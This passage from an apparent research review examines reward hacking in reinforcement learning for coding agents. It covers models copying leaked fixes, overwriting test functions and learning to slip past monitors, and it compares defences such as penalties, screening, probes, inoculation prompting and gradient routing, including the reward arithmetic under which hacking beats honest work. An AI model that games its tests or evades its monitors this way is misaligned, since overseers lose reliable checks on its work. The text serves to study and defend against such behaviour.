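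The model may have declined because it became worse at debugging, or because it started copying fixes for bugs it could still repair. Copying is a plausible explanation because the model had recently been solving more tasks cleanly, and training rewarded copied and original patches equally. But a model that stops writing its own fixes also stops getting better at it, and later updates may erode the skill it has. Testing both final models in a sealed environment would show how much of the decline came from lost skill.

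The monitored model may also have gained clean passes by learning to avoid detection. If it had simply switched to equally effective shortcuts that the monitor missed, its ordinary score should have stayed near that of the unsuppressed model. Instead, it fell by 7.7 points, which suggests that the model lost much of the advantage of cheating, though some of its clean passes may still be undetected hacks.

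### Large training runs in cleaned environments

Xiaomi and the Maco-RL team both cleaned their environments during large-scale training, but neither measured how this affected the models' skill.

Xiaomi combined several defences for MiMo-V2.6. Before reinforcement learning, it trained the models on examples in which an attempt to cheat was followed by a correction and honest work. During reinforcement learning, a grading model compared all the rollouts in a group. If it confirmed that a rollout depended on a leaked answer, it set that rollout's reward to zero before the algorithm calculated the advantages. This has the same effect as closing the exploit in the eight-rollout example. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout training.

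Both models improved under these conditions. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the larger MiMo-V2.6-Pro rose from 58.4% to 72.6% and the smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash from 48.7% to 65.7%. Because these gains are measured against the starting models, they show that agents can learn a lot in cleaned environments, but not whether they would have learned less with the leaks in place.

The closest thing to a test is a pair of smaller runs that trained Flash only on code, with and without the grading model. The pass rate on DeepSWE kept rising through step 52 in the run with the grading model. Without it, attempts quickly grew longer, more of them hit the length limit, and the gains were hard to sustain. However, the grading model also ranked correct solutions by quality and shifted advantage towards the better ones. If hacks were as rare in these runs as in the main run, this ranking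 probably explains more of the difference than removing rewards for cheating does.

The defences may also have worked less well than the 2% figure suggests. Gui tested MiMo-V2.6-Flash in a sealed environment and found that it still searched for the published fix on several tasks. Gui believes models learn to do this in training environments that leak the answer, but studied only finished models and so cannot confirm it. Gui also cites a 2026 post by the evaluation company Vals AI titled "Two-Thirds of MiMo v2.6's Coding Tasks Leak the Answer". If that holds for the tasks used in training, the hack agent missed many leaks.

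Maco-RL trains one agent on several kinds of task at once, including CodeWorld, a set of tasks in which the agent must add a feature to an existing project. In one early run, before the environments were repaired, the model used leaked code in 12.33% of all CodeWorld rollouts and in 42.84% of those that earned a reward. Rollouts that used leaked code were therefore about 5.3 times as likely to earn a reward as the others. With a difference that large, training would strongly reinforce the search for leaks.

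Zhang and colleagues responded by removing the revealing parts of the git history, the build files, the installed copies of the target projects and any duplicate source folders. They also restored the test files before grading to undo any changes by the agent. Their final version of Qwen3.8-27B averaged 67.0 over five benchmarks, up from 61.4 before training. On FeatureBench, the benchmark most like CodeWorld, its test pass rate was 3.9 points higher than before training (95% confidence interval −1.9 to 9.9). As with MiMo-V2.6, the only comparison is with the starting model, and Zhang and colleagues do not compare models trained before and after the repairs.

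CodeWorld also illustrates a drawback of removing leaks from hard tasks. A weaker screening model failed all eight of its attempts on about 83% of the tasks. With the leak closed, the agent may get no reward on many of these tasks and so learn nothing from them.

Zhang and colleagues addressed this by using about a quarter of the rollouts on unsolved tasks and most of the rest on tasks that the model solved occasionally. After 25 steps, the model passed 42.87% of FeatureBench tests, compared with 39.78% when they sampled tasks uniformly. The confidence interval for the difference was −2.21 to 8.51 points, so the benefit is uncertain. Still, this sampling method is a reasonable way to help a model use a cleaned environment, because it directs practice to tasks where honest work can earn a reward.

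A separate flaw in Maco-RL shows more clearly how training changed after a repair. In its office tasks, a language-model judge was too lenient towards malformed tool calls, which the system could not carry out. One rollout earned full reward even though the system had rejected 90 of its calls. Malformed calls spread until the model could hardly use its tools, and rewards collapsed. Milder penalties and shorter attempts only postponed further collapses. Zhang and colleagues then ended each rollout with zero reward at its first malformed call, and training was stable for the remaining 100 steps. This is good evidence that the leniency was damaging the model's ability to act at all, but weaker evidence about its skill at the office tasks, because the repairs were tracked by training reward and not by an independent test.

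### Wrong patches that pass the benchmark

Even when an agent has no access to a leaked solution, a patch that passes SWE-bench's tests may be wrong, because some of the tests are weak. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write incorrect patches for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks and ran the official tests on them. At least one incorrect patch passed on 14 of the tasks. The first round of attempts found nine of these, and two more rounds, in which the model could learn from its failures, found the other five. On R2E-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents, Rajan made one attempt per task, and incorrect patches passed on 4 of the 16 tasks where the check could be completed.

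Rajan then looked at the published results of 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified. Among tasks that human developers rated as similarly difficult, pass rates were 14.14 points higher on the hackable tasks than on the others, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.80 to 16.48. The difference was positive for 123 of the submissions. If the whole difference came from incorrect patches, weak tests would add about 4 points to the average score on the 49 tasks, since 14 of them were hackable.

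But the comparison is observational, so the true effect could be smaller. Nobody assigned weak tests to tasks at random, and tasks with weak tests may also be easier to solve properly. When Rajan adjusted for difficulty, the original gap of 25.64 points shrank by nearly half, and a finer measure of difficulty might remove more. The confidence interval also makes the result look more certain than it is. All 134 submissions attempted the same 49 tasks from only two projects, so adding more submissions cannot show whether other tasks would give the same result.

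The Qwen Team's clean scores on SWE-bench Verified therefore probably count some wrong patches as correct. Both models were graded on the same tests, so the error partly cancels in the comparison. It would not cancel if one model had become better at passing weak tests without fixing the bug, and a monitor looking for stolen solutions could easily miss that change.

Rajan does not claim that repairing the tests would improve training, and a careless repair could make it worse. A language model wrote new tests meant to catch the incorrect patches, but of the 105 that gave a clear result, 65 failed on the correct reference solution. Some were based on a misunderstanding of what the code was supposed to do, and others could not run at all. Used as a reward, such tests would have rejected correct work. Yet a second language model, acting as judge, had approved the repairs to 10 of the 11 tasks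 that Rajan tried to fix. When each new test was first run on the reference solution and replacements were requested for those that failed, 9 of the 11 tasks ended up with repairs that passed this check.

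## Penalising or discarding rollouts flagged as hacks

Developers who cannot close an exploit can use a monitor to flag the rollouts that contain it. They can then lower the reward of the flagged rollouts (a penalty) or drop them from the update (screening). Both methods leave the flaw in the environment, so the result depends on how accurately the monitor distinguishes hacks from honest work.

### How a flag changes the update

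Both methods act after the verifier has scored the rollouts and before GRPO turns the scores into advantages. A penalty lowers the flagged rewards, and GRPO then computes the mean and standard deviation of all the rewards, including the lowered ones. Screening leaves the flagged rollouts out of the mean and standard deviation and assigns them no advantage.

In the Leetcode environment that Wong and colleagues used, code earns 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing the tests. Take the earlier group of eight rollouts, with two correct solutions, two hacks and four failures, and suppose that all eight compile and the monitor makes no mistakes. The advantages are:

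| Rollouts | No suppression | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 6 | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct | +1.00 | +1.73 | +1.41 | +1.41 |
| 2 hacked | +1.00 | −0.58 | −1.41 | none |
| 4 failed | −1.00 | −0.58 | 0.00 | −0.71 |

A penalty of 3 removes exactly what the hack gained, so the advantages are the same as if the exploit had been closed. A penalty of 6 makes hacking worse than failing. Under screening, the average advantage of the six honest attempts is zero. The update favours correct solutions over failures, but it does not favour honest attempts over hacking.

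Suppose the monitor also flags one of the two correct solutions by mistake. With a penalty of 3, that solution gets an advantage of −0.38, the same as a failure, so training makes correct code less likely. With screening, the model only loses one good example. A hack that the monitor misses keeps its full reward under either method, so training reinforces it as strongly as a correct solution.

### Perfect monitors and three seeds

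Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) compared the two methods in *Steering RL Training*, using an earlier version of the Leetcode environment. They trained Qwen3-4B for 200 steps on 992 problems, with three seeds for each setting, and tested it on 113 others with ten attempts at each. The starting model solved about 12% of the test problems and almost never tried to overwrite the test function. In every unsuppressed run, the model discovered this exploit, typically within 80 to 100 steps. When the exploit was available during testing, the resulting models hacked in about 79% of responses. In another 14%, they solved the problem but also overwrote the test function.

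The perfect monitor used the results of the real tests and flagged a rollout only if the code passed the model's own version of the tests but failed the real ones. With this monitor, a penalty of 3 kept hacking at about 0%, and screening kept it at 0.9%. With the exploit disabled for all models, both the penalised and the screened models solved more problems than the clean run. The study gives a p-value below 0.01 for this advantage but does not state its size in the text.

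Taken at face value, the model learned more in a flawed environment with a good monitor than in a clean environment. Wong, Engels and Nanda offer two tentative explanations. The model may do something like hacking even in the clean environment, for instance by defining test functions under other names, which would be hard to detect. Or hacking may be linked to poor reasoning in general, so that discouraging hacking also improves reasoning. They say the result needs further investigation.

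The rewards make the better performance harder to explain, at least for the penalty. A penalised hack earns 0.5, the same as a wrong program with a fake test function would earn in the clean environment. With a perfect monitor, any given response would therefore get almost the same reward in both environments, so neither explanation accounts for the penalised run doing better. One remaining difference is that the prompt named the test function only in the flawed environment.

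The advantage could also be due to chance. The significance test pooled the three runs and compared average scores problem by problem, so it checks whether the advantage would hold on other problems, but not whether it would recur in other training runs. *Steering RL Training* warns that results varied a lot between seeds.

### Less accurate monitors

To see how good a monitor has to be, Wong, Engels and Nanda randomly flipped some of the perfect monitor's labels to make it 90% or 70% accurate. They also tried two monitors that a developer could build in practice. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and the other was a language-model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5.

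Across the runs, final coding performance fell as monitor accuracy fell, with a correlation of 0.83 under screening and 0.75 under penalties. At equal monitor accuracy, screened models solved 2.3 percentage points more of the problems than penalised ones (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). This gap would be expected if a false alarm under screening only discards a legitimate rollout, while one under a penalty trains the model against it.

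Penalties stopped hacking better than screening did. Only one penalised run ended with the model hacking in more than 20% of responses, compared with four screened runs. The judge caught roughly 85% to 95% of hacks during training but was right only about half the time overall, so it must have flagged many honest responses. Penalising the responses it flagged still gave some protection, but two of the three runs that screened them out ended in hacking. With the judge, models learned much less under either method than they did with the probe or the perfect monitor.

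Screening also failed in a way that penalties cannot, because it shrinks the batch. In one run the monitor was eventually discarding more than half of the rollouts. Correct solutions were rare, so a few missed hacks supplied most of the positive signal in the rollouts that remained, and hacking took over within a few steps.

*Steering RL Training* concludes that a monitor can match the clean run without being perfect. This conclusion relies on perfect monitors having outperformed the clean run. If they did so by chance, monitors have less room for error than the study suggests.

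### Ten seeds instead of three

The follow-up by Wong and colleagues used ten seeds for each setting, 400 steps and 238 test problems. It again found that, among monitors with random errors, more accurate ones led to better coding performance. But it did not repeat the claim that perfect monitors beat clean training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a conference version of the work, describes the best results only as "comparable" to those of models trained without the exploit. The advantage over clean training is best regarded as unconfirmed.

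Perfect screening also looked worse with more runs. Four of the ten ended in hacking, even though the monitor removed every successful hack. This happened because the monitor did not count a rollout as a hack if it overwrote the test function but also solved the problem. Such rollouts kept their full reward. The monitor also let through failed hacks, in which the code did not pass even the model's own tests. Overwriting could therefore spread alongside correct solutions, and since screening carries no penalty, nothing taught the model to avoid it.

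The three earlier runs with perfect screening had no such outbreak. If each run has a 40% chance of ending in hacking, all three would avoid it about one time in five, so the two results are compatible. The earlier runs were also half as long.

Jiang and colleagues instead train their monitor to flag any attempted shortcut, whether or not it works, because they think training should discourage failed attempts too. This would close the gap left by perfect screening, but it would also flag some programs that solve the problem.

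In reinforcement learning with Qwen3-8B, strong penalties based on this monitor cut the share of passing solutions that cheated from 82–91% to 1–5%. Jiang and colleagues report that the model kept producing honest, correct solutions. However, the share of cheating among passes can fall without any gain in skill, because the hacked passes disappear. The prompts also encouraged shortcuts, so the initial cheating rate was unusually high.

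In the ten-seed study, most runs penalised by a judge or a probe without access to the right answers still ended in hacking. The probe also left the model slightly below its starting performance. The probe result seems to contradict the earlier study, where a probe penalty prevented hacking in all three runs. The results probably differ because the earlier probe was trained on hacks from the same kind of environment, while the later one was trained on general examples of deception. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from their own unsuppressed runs, it suppressed hacking too. But a developer can build such a probe only after discovering the exploit, and by then it may be simpler to fix the environment.

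Models can also learn to evade an imperfect monitor during training, so the monitor's accuracy before training is a poor predictor of how well it will work. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) likewise found that neither penalising flagged rollouts nor filtering them out prevented hacking when the monitor was imperfect.

Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully removed reward hacking without affecting performance. This probably means that every method left some hacking or fell short of clean training. The finding doesn't imply that suppression made models worse than leaving the exploit open. With their best judge, GLM 5.1, the model solved 19.4% of test problems, up from roughly 12% before training.

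### When honest work pays

Whether a penalty works depends partly on simple arithmetic. Suppose the monitor is wrong about a fraction e of all rollouts, and the penalty is 3. A hack earns 3.5 before the penalty and loses 3 whenever the monitor catches it, which happens with probability 1 − e. Its average reward is:

3.5 − 3 × (1 − e) = 0.5 + 3e

An honest attempt earns 0.5 for compiling. It earns 3 more if it solves the problem, with probability p, and loses 3 if the monitor flags it by mistake, with probability e. Its average reward is:

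0.5 + 3p − 3e

Honest work therefore earns more reward than hacking when p is greater than 2e. With a 90% accurate monitor, that requires the model to solve more than 20% of the problems it tries, and with a 70% accurate monitor, more than 60%. At 50% accuracy the flags are random, and hacking earns more unless the model solves every problem.

Wong and colleagues calculate average rewards for their model, which was solving about 35% of training problems when hacking tended to break out. With a 90% accurate monitor, the formulas give 0.8 for hacking and about 1.25 for honest work. With a 70% accurate monitor, hacking earns more, at 1.4 compared with 0.65 for honest work.

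The runs fit this rule only partly. In the ten-seed study, final performance under monitors that erred at random followed the expected value of hacking. In the three-seed study, however, the only penalised run that broke out had a 90% accurate monitor, and none of the runs with a 70% accurate monitor broke out.

One reason is that hacking has to get started before its average reward matters. In the run where hacking took hold, a few hacks got past the monitor by chance at around step 50, so hacking briefly appeared to be very highly rewarded. By step 100, hacks made up about a fifth of all rollouts and received the predicted reward of 0.8. A run in which fewer early hacks happen to get through may never reach that point, even with a worse monitor.

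GRPO compares rollouts on the same problem, so whether hacking gets more reward than honest work depends on the solve rate for that problem. With a 90% accurate monitor, honest work on a problem the model never solves gets an average reward of 0.2, while hacking gets 0.8. Hacking can therefore get more reward on many problems even when the overall solve rate is above the threshold. This is another reason why easier training sets led to less hacking.

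### Real monitors and larger penalties

Real monitors seldom miss hacks and flag honest work at the same rate. If m is the share of hacks that the monitor misses and f is the share of honest attempts that it flags, the same calculation gives:

honest work pays when p > m + f

The table applies this to simulated monitors and to error rates that Wong and colleagues measured before training.

| Monitor | Hacks missed (%) | Honest work flagged (%) | Solve rate needed (%) |
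|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Probe, standard threshold | 49 | 9.6 | 59 |
| Probe, more sensitive threshold | 12 | 39.7 | 52 |
| Qwen3 235B as judge | 32.7 | 3.5 | 36 |
| GLM 5.1 as judge | 33.0 | 4.2 | 37 |

At a solve rate of 35%, hacking earns clearly more reward than honest work under the probe and about the same under the judges. It is therefore unsurprising that most runs with the probe or the Qwen judge ended in hacking, even without assuming any change in the monitor's accuracy.

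But the rule does not explain all of these results. The two judges had almost the same error rates before training, yet the model finished at 19.4% with GLM 5.1 and 12.7% with Qwen3 235B. The randomly wrong monitor with 70% accuracy did at least as well as the Qwen judge, although the rule predicts it would do much worse. The rule does not account for how a real monitor's error rates change as the model changes. The GLM judge lost less of its accuracy during training, and random errors have no pattern for the model to learn.

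A larger penalty lowers the solve rate that honest work needs. For a penalty of size k, the condition becomes:

p > 1 − k × (1 − m − f) / 3

The term 1 − m − f is again Youden's index, here for the monitor as a detector of hacks. If the penalty k is larger than 3 divided by this index, honest work has a higher expected reward than hacking at any solve rate. For the 90% accurate monitor, the penalty must exceed 3.75. *Steering RL Training* suggests a penalty of 4 for the run that failed, which would have been enough. For the 70% accurate monitor, the penalty would have to exceed 7.5.

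The formula also shows why small penalties fail. With a penalty of 1.5, even with a perfect monitor, hacking earns more reward on average than an honest attempt unless the model solves more than half of its problems. When Wong and colleagues halved the penalty to 1.5, hacking did not fall at all.

### What false alarms cost

Raising the penalty makes each false alarm more harmful. With a penalty of 3, a genuine attempt that compiles but fails the tests gets a reward of −2.5 if the monitor flags it, while an empty response gets 0. On a hard problem where the monitor flags most attempts, an empty response can get the highest reward in the group.

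In 12 of Wong and colleagues' 670 training runs, the model learned to do that. It submitted code that returned its input unchanged or printed "Hello, world!", or it filled the response with blank space. They count such a collapse as a failure alongside hacking. Two of the 12 runs involved partial credit for passing some tests, which can cause a similar collapse without a monitor.

The risk was much higher in one design, where the penalty was proportional to the monitor's score and could reach 6. Almost every response lost some reward, and the average penalty was nearly as large as the reward for solving the problem. Four runs in ten collapsed. Collapse hurts genuine performance more than many of the hacks the penalty was meant to prevent, because the model stops producing solutions altogether.

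Wong and colleagues nevertheless recommend sensitive monitors, which catch more hacks but raise more false alarms, because weak or infrequent penalties did not stop the hacking. For probes, they recommend screening out flagged examples instead of penalising them. Combining screening with a sensitive monitor makes sense because false alarms do less harm when they only remove examples, and the monitor also removes many of the attempted hacks that perfect screening had let through. Developers still have to watch how much the monitor discards, because over-screening led to hacking in the earlier study.

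### Penalising rollouts that resemble shortcuts

Wu and Tang tried to detect hacks without needing examples of hacking. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about situations unrelated to coding, with one sentence in each pair describing gaming a measure and the other describing doing the job properly. They computed the average difference in the model's internal activations across 60 of these pairs to get a "shortcut" direction, then scored each rollout by how far its activations lay along that direction. The score separated hacks from other rollouts with an AUC of 97, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Directions for verbosity, formality and code style had AUCs of only 51 to 57.

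Their method, Advantage Modification, lowers the reward of rollouts with high scores before GRPO computes the advantages. It first expresses each score as z, the number of standard deviations above the group's average, and leaves rollouts below the average alone. They tested an additive version, which subtracts an amount that grows with z, and a multiplicative version, which worked better. For a rollout with a reward of r and a score above the average, the multiplicative version gives:

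new reward = r × (1 − α × σ(z))

Here σ(z) is a curve that rises from 0.5 at the average score towards 1 for very high scores, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a hack has a reward of 3.5 and a score one standard deviation above the average. With α = 1, its reward falls to 0.94, still more than the 0.5 a failed program gets. With α = 2, its reward falls to −1.6. This probably explains why Phi-4-mini's hacking rate fell from 84.0% to 24.9% when Wu and Tang raised α from 1 to 2.

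Four models were trained while able to rewrite the test function, and their accuracy was then measured with the function protected. The table shows the results for the multiplicative version as percentages. The models were not trained on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems.

| Model | Training | Hacking rate | Leetcode | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Unsuppressed | 99.9 | 1.2 | 57.3 |
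| | Suppressed | 24.9 | 12.0 | 65.2 |
| | Clean | 2.5 | 15.2 | 68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Unsuppressed | 78.9 | 1.9 | 43.2 |
| | Suppressed | 15.1 | 5.1 | 47.6 |
| | Clean | 1.9 | 6.8 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Unsuppressed | 79.0 | 11.5 | 58.6 |
| | Suppressed | 18.1 | 20.1 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Unsuppressed | 75.2 | 14.0 | 62.8 |
| | Suppressed | 16.0 | 24.5 | 67.1 |

Suppression raised Leetcode accuracy in all four models, by 3.2 to 10.8 points. It closed about three quarters of the gap between the unsuppressed and clean runs for Phi, and about two thirds for Llama. Because these gains are measured against the unsuppressed run, they are direct evidence that suppressing an exploit can raise genuine performance.

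Without suppression, Phi failed almost every Leetcode problem but still solved 57.3% of HumanEval, so it could clearly still program. Much of its Leetcode collapse may come from a habit of faking the tests on problems like those it trained on, which persisted after faking stopped earning reward. But its HumanEval score was also about 11 points below the clean run's, so some of the harm extended beyond the training problems. Suppression recovered about 8 of those points.

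Other countermeasures helped less. A penalty based on Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge brought Phi to 8.1% on Leetcode and Llama to 4.3%. A lower hacking rate did not always go with a higher score. Phi hacked less often under the additive version (64.8%) than when the shortcut direction was blocked while it wrote its rollouts (72.3%), but it also scored lower on Leetcode, at 4.2% against 6.1%.

Some hacking remained in every suppressed model, perhaps partly because the score compares each rollout with its own group. Even if every rollout in a group is a hack, those with below-average scores keep their full reward.

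Wu and Tang also report only one score for each setting, without a range across seeds, and they chose α using Phi's results, which may inflate that model's scores. Their tables omit the starting models' scores, so it is unclear how much of the recovered performance the models learned in training and how much they already had. Training lasted 200 steps, half as long as in the ten-seed study, which gave the models less time to adapt to the penalty.

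### Penalties where there is no exploit

A developer who does not know whether an environment has a flaw might leave a penalty on all the time, so it matters whether the penalty lowers performance when there is no flaw. Wu and Tang tested this by applying the same methods in clean training. With the multiplicative version, Phi scored 15.0% on Leetcode instead of 15.2%, and 67.8% on HumanEval instead of 68.2%. Llama's Leetcode score stayed at 6.8%, and its HumanEval score rose from 48.7% to 50.6%.

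The additive version may have lowered performance more. Phi's score fell from 15.2% to 12.7% on Leetcode and to 65.2% on HumanEval. Wu and Tang attribute all the differences in clean training to chance in the test sets, and they may be right, since each setting has only one score. But if the Leetcode drop is real, it is a large loss for a precaution.

The multiplicative version did surprisingly little harm to task performance. With α = 2, the formula cancels or reverses the reward of every rollout with an above-average shortcut score, and nearly every group contains some of these, even if all its rollouts are honest. The most likely explanation is that among honest rollouts the shortcut score has little to do with whether the code is correct. The false alarms would then be close to random, and random rejections of correct answers only slowed learning in the arithmetic experiments by Egashira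 and colleagues.

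## Limiting what the model learns from a hack

Developers can also leave the exploit open and the reward unchanged, but try to stop the model from keeping the habit of hacking. They can change the training prompt, restrict the updates, or store what the model learns from hacks in parameters that they later delete.

Because the reward stays the same, the model gains nothing by fooling a monitor. But the hack keeps its advantage, which weakens or even cancels the training signal for correct solutions, as in the eight-rollout example. A method could therefore completely remove the model's tendency to hack and still leave it less skilled than clean training would have.

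### Permission to hack in the training prompt

Inoculation prompting adds text to the training prompt that permits or encourages the exploit, then removes that text at test time. This is meant to teach the model to hack only when it has permission. For example, one prompt in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes a program that exits before the tests can fail. The model is then asked to hack at every opportunity, on the grounds that this helps developers understand their environments.

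*Steering RL Training* tried several such prompts in the Leetcode environment, with three runs for each. One prompt said that the model's only goal was to pass the evaluation tests. Another asked the model to look for weaknesses in the environment. Some versions also explained how to overwrite the test function.

Protection against hacking was modest and unreliable. Some models rarely hacked once the prompt was removed, while others had learned the exploit almost completely. The most protective prompt, which combined the instruction to pass the tests with the explanation of the exploit, also lowered coding performance the most. The study charts these results but does not state the percentages.

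Less practice is a likely reason for the drop in genuine performance. A model that can use the exploit from the first step has less need to solve problems, and its honest solutions compete with hacks that nearly always succeed. The study did not test this explanation. The best prompt, like the probe trained on known hacks, requires the developer to have already found the exploit.

Khalifa and colleagues got a clearer result on hacking in their arithmetic game. They added a sentence to the training prompt saying that the test would pass perfectly if the model made no errors. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B hacked nearly 100% of the time with this sentence and almost never without it. This comparison measures only hacking, and a model that stops editing the test may still fail to find the right expression. When the models hacked nearly every time, training also had very few honest solutions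 to reinforce.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* measured both outcomes in the same game, again with Qwen3-8B. When every training problem could be hacked, inoculation prompting reduced hacking without eliminating it, and the model solved fewer problems than one trained with the paper's own method. When only half the problems could be hacked, inoculation prompting matched that method on both measures, and all the methods reached about the same genuine performance, probably because the model could still earn reward on the other half only by solving the problems. How much inoculation prompting lowers genuine performance may therefore depend on what share of the training problems can't be hacked.

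The best-known use of inoculation prompting was in a study of misalignment, which provides little evidence about skill. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied whether a model that learns to hack also starts to misbehave in unrelated ways. They found that inoculation prompting reduced this unrelated misbehavior in a larger model trained in production environments at Anthropic. According to *Steering RL Training*, they did not investigate how the method affected task performance at test time or how much of the hacking the model had learned.

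Giving the same permission through training documents seems to work less well. *Shallow Beliefs* reports that fine-tuning a model on synthetic documents that present hacking as acceptable did not stop misalignment from spreading once the model learned to hack. This result is also about misalignment, not task performance.

### Permission added only for the update

Recontextualization, which Azarbal and colleagues introduced in December 2025, uses one prompt to generate a rollout and another to learn from it. The model attempts the task with a prompt that doesn't include permission to hack. Training then adds that permission to the prompt before calculating the update, as if it had been there during the attempt.

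Ordinary inoculation makes the model hack more while it generates rollouts, which leaves fewer honest attempts. Recontextualization doesn't encourage hacking at that stage, so more of the attempts should be honest. If the model still hacks, the update mainly strengthens hacking in response to a prompt that users will not write.

The method may have a drawback, because training also links honest solutions to the permissive prompt. The model must then transfer the useful skill to ordinary prompts without transferring the hack. Azarbal and colleagues present the method as a way to reduce specification gaming, a broader term that includes reward hacking. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* describes it as related to inoculation prompting but does not test it, so the paper cannot show how the method compares on genuine performance.

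### Keeping updates in trusted directions

Another approach restricts how training can change the model's parameters. A KL penalty is the familiar version, and researchers have also tested limits on policy change in simulated control tasks. A KL penalty can block useful learning along with hacking, so more selective methods try to block only the changes that lead to hacks.

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) first compared a clean training run with one that ended in hacking. For each run, they found the direction in which training had changed the parameters most, at step 20 and again at step 80. The two directions had an average similarity of about 0.8 in the clean run, where 1 means identical. The similarity was roughly 0.2 lower in the hacking run, and fell below 0.1 in some layers. The comparison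 shows that hacking occurred alongside a larger change of direction, but not that one caused the other.

Their method, trusted-direction projection, first trains the model briefly on clean worked examples. It records the main directions in which this changes each weight matrix, and then allows reinforcement learning to move the model only in those directions:

G′ = U Λ Uᵀ G

Here G is the original gradient, the change that training would otherwise make to the weights. The columns of U are the trusted directions, and Λ weights each one by its share of the change during clean training. If the first of two trusted directions accounted for three quarters of that change, the method multiplies the gradient by 0.75 along the first and by 0.25 along the second. It removes the part of the gradient outside the trusted directions.

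They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems with an exploit planted in the prompt. The table shows the true reward, measured with the exploit removed. An epoch is one pass through the training problems. Sharpness-aware minimisation is an existing method that makes training less sensitive to small changes in the parameters.

| Training | Highest true reward | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
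|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuppressed | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Projection, 1 direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, 5 directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, 10 directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

After two epochs, projection was ahead of the unsuppressed run by more than 0.5, almost entirely because the unsuppressed run collapsed. At their best points, the runs differed by only 0.017 to 0.036, so projection mostly preserved performance that ordinary training reached and then lost. This is still useful because a developer who sees only the proxy reward would not know when to stop training.

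Projection with more than one direction seems to delay hacking rather than prevent it. Without suppression, proxy reward levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps. The runs with 5 and 10 directions stayed free of hacking only until about step 200, while the run with a single direction had not reached the 0.9 level by step 400. If the reported batch size counts rollouts, two epochs are about 190 steps, so the table stops just before the runs with 5 and 10 directions start hacking.

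Deng, Huang and colleagues call the study preliminary. It covers one small model and one exploit. The table has no score for the starting model, so readers can't tell what the model learned under projection from what it already knew. The method also needs clean examples of the task. Learning a skill that these examples don't exercise might require changes in directions that the projection removes.

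### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

Gradient regularization, which failed in that comparison, starts from a different idea about hacks. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that hacks often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward. A judge model might accept a wrong answer in one peculiar format, for example, and reject it after a small change. Real quality should vary more smoothly, so training should prefer broad, flat areas of high reward. The method subtracts a penalty for steepness:

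maximise: average reward − γ × ‖∇J‖²

In this formula, J is the average proxy reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the model's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. To save compute, the method estimates the penalty's effect from the difference between two gradients, one at the current parameters and one a small step away.

Ackermann and colleagues illustrate this with Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. A slightly larger model with access to the right answers judged the responses. In ordinary training, the gradient grew when the model began to fool the judge, and true reward collapsed. With regularization, the model avoided the hack and reached a higher true reward.

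They also report better results than a KL penalty in their other experiments. In training on human preferences, a GPT model acting as judge preferred the regularized model's responses more often. In mathematics with a rule-based verifier, regularization kept the model from focusing too much on answer format. The KL comparison usefully tests one form of suppression against another, but it does not isolate the gain over an unsuppressed run.

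Ackermann and colleagues' theory supports the method only under strong assumptions. It treats responses as points in a continuous space, where nearby responses have similar true rewards, but language models produce discrete text. They also acknowledge not having shown that regularization keeps training out of flat regions where the reward is wrong.

A flat but wrong region may explain why the method only delayed the collapse in the mathematics experiment with the planted exploit. An exploit that works the same way on every problem may still earn reward after small changes to the model's parameters. Fooling a judge with one odd format is more easily disrupted by such changes. This explanation remains untested, because the settings also differed in other ways, including model size. Even so, after one epoch, regularization had kept true reward at 0.39, about twice that of the unsuppressed run.

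*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* limits a different part of the model's behaviour. It applies a KL penalty only to the model's predictions of the words in the prompt, to stop training from altering how the model represents the task while leaving the response free to change. Across three tasks, this kept hacking below 3%, compared with up to 100% under standard training, but a low hacking rate alone does not show that the model learned more of the task.

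### Storing hacks in parameters that can be deleted

Gradient routing lets the model learn the hack but is meant to confine it to a part that developers can remove. In the version that *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* calls GRAFT, developers keep the original model fixed and add two sets of new neurons to every layer, one to keep and one to delete after training. Rollouts that a monitor flags update only the removable set, at double strength, while all other rollouts update both sets.

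In the eight-rollout example, with both hacks flagged, the surviving set of neurons gets an advantage of 1.33 from each correct solution and −0.67 from each failure. Screening gives nearly the same values, 1.41 and −0.71. The two methods differ mainly in how they affect hacks that the monitor misses. When flagged hacks still earn full reward during training, the model has less incentive to find hacks the monitor can't detect. If it does find one, the removable neurons may also store part of what it learns from that hack, although the paper describes its evidence for this as weak.

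The main experiment used the arithmetic game and a monitor that recognised only one exploit, in which the model replaces the test with one that always passes. With a penalty, the model stopped replacing the test but learned to delete the rule that each number must be used once, which it did in about 26% of rollouts. With routing, the full model replaced the test in up to 38% of rollouts. After the removable neurons were deleted, it hacked in 1.6% of cases, compared with 4.7% for the starting model.

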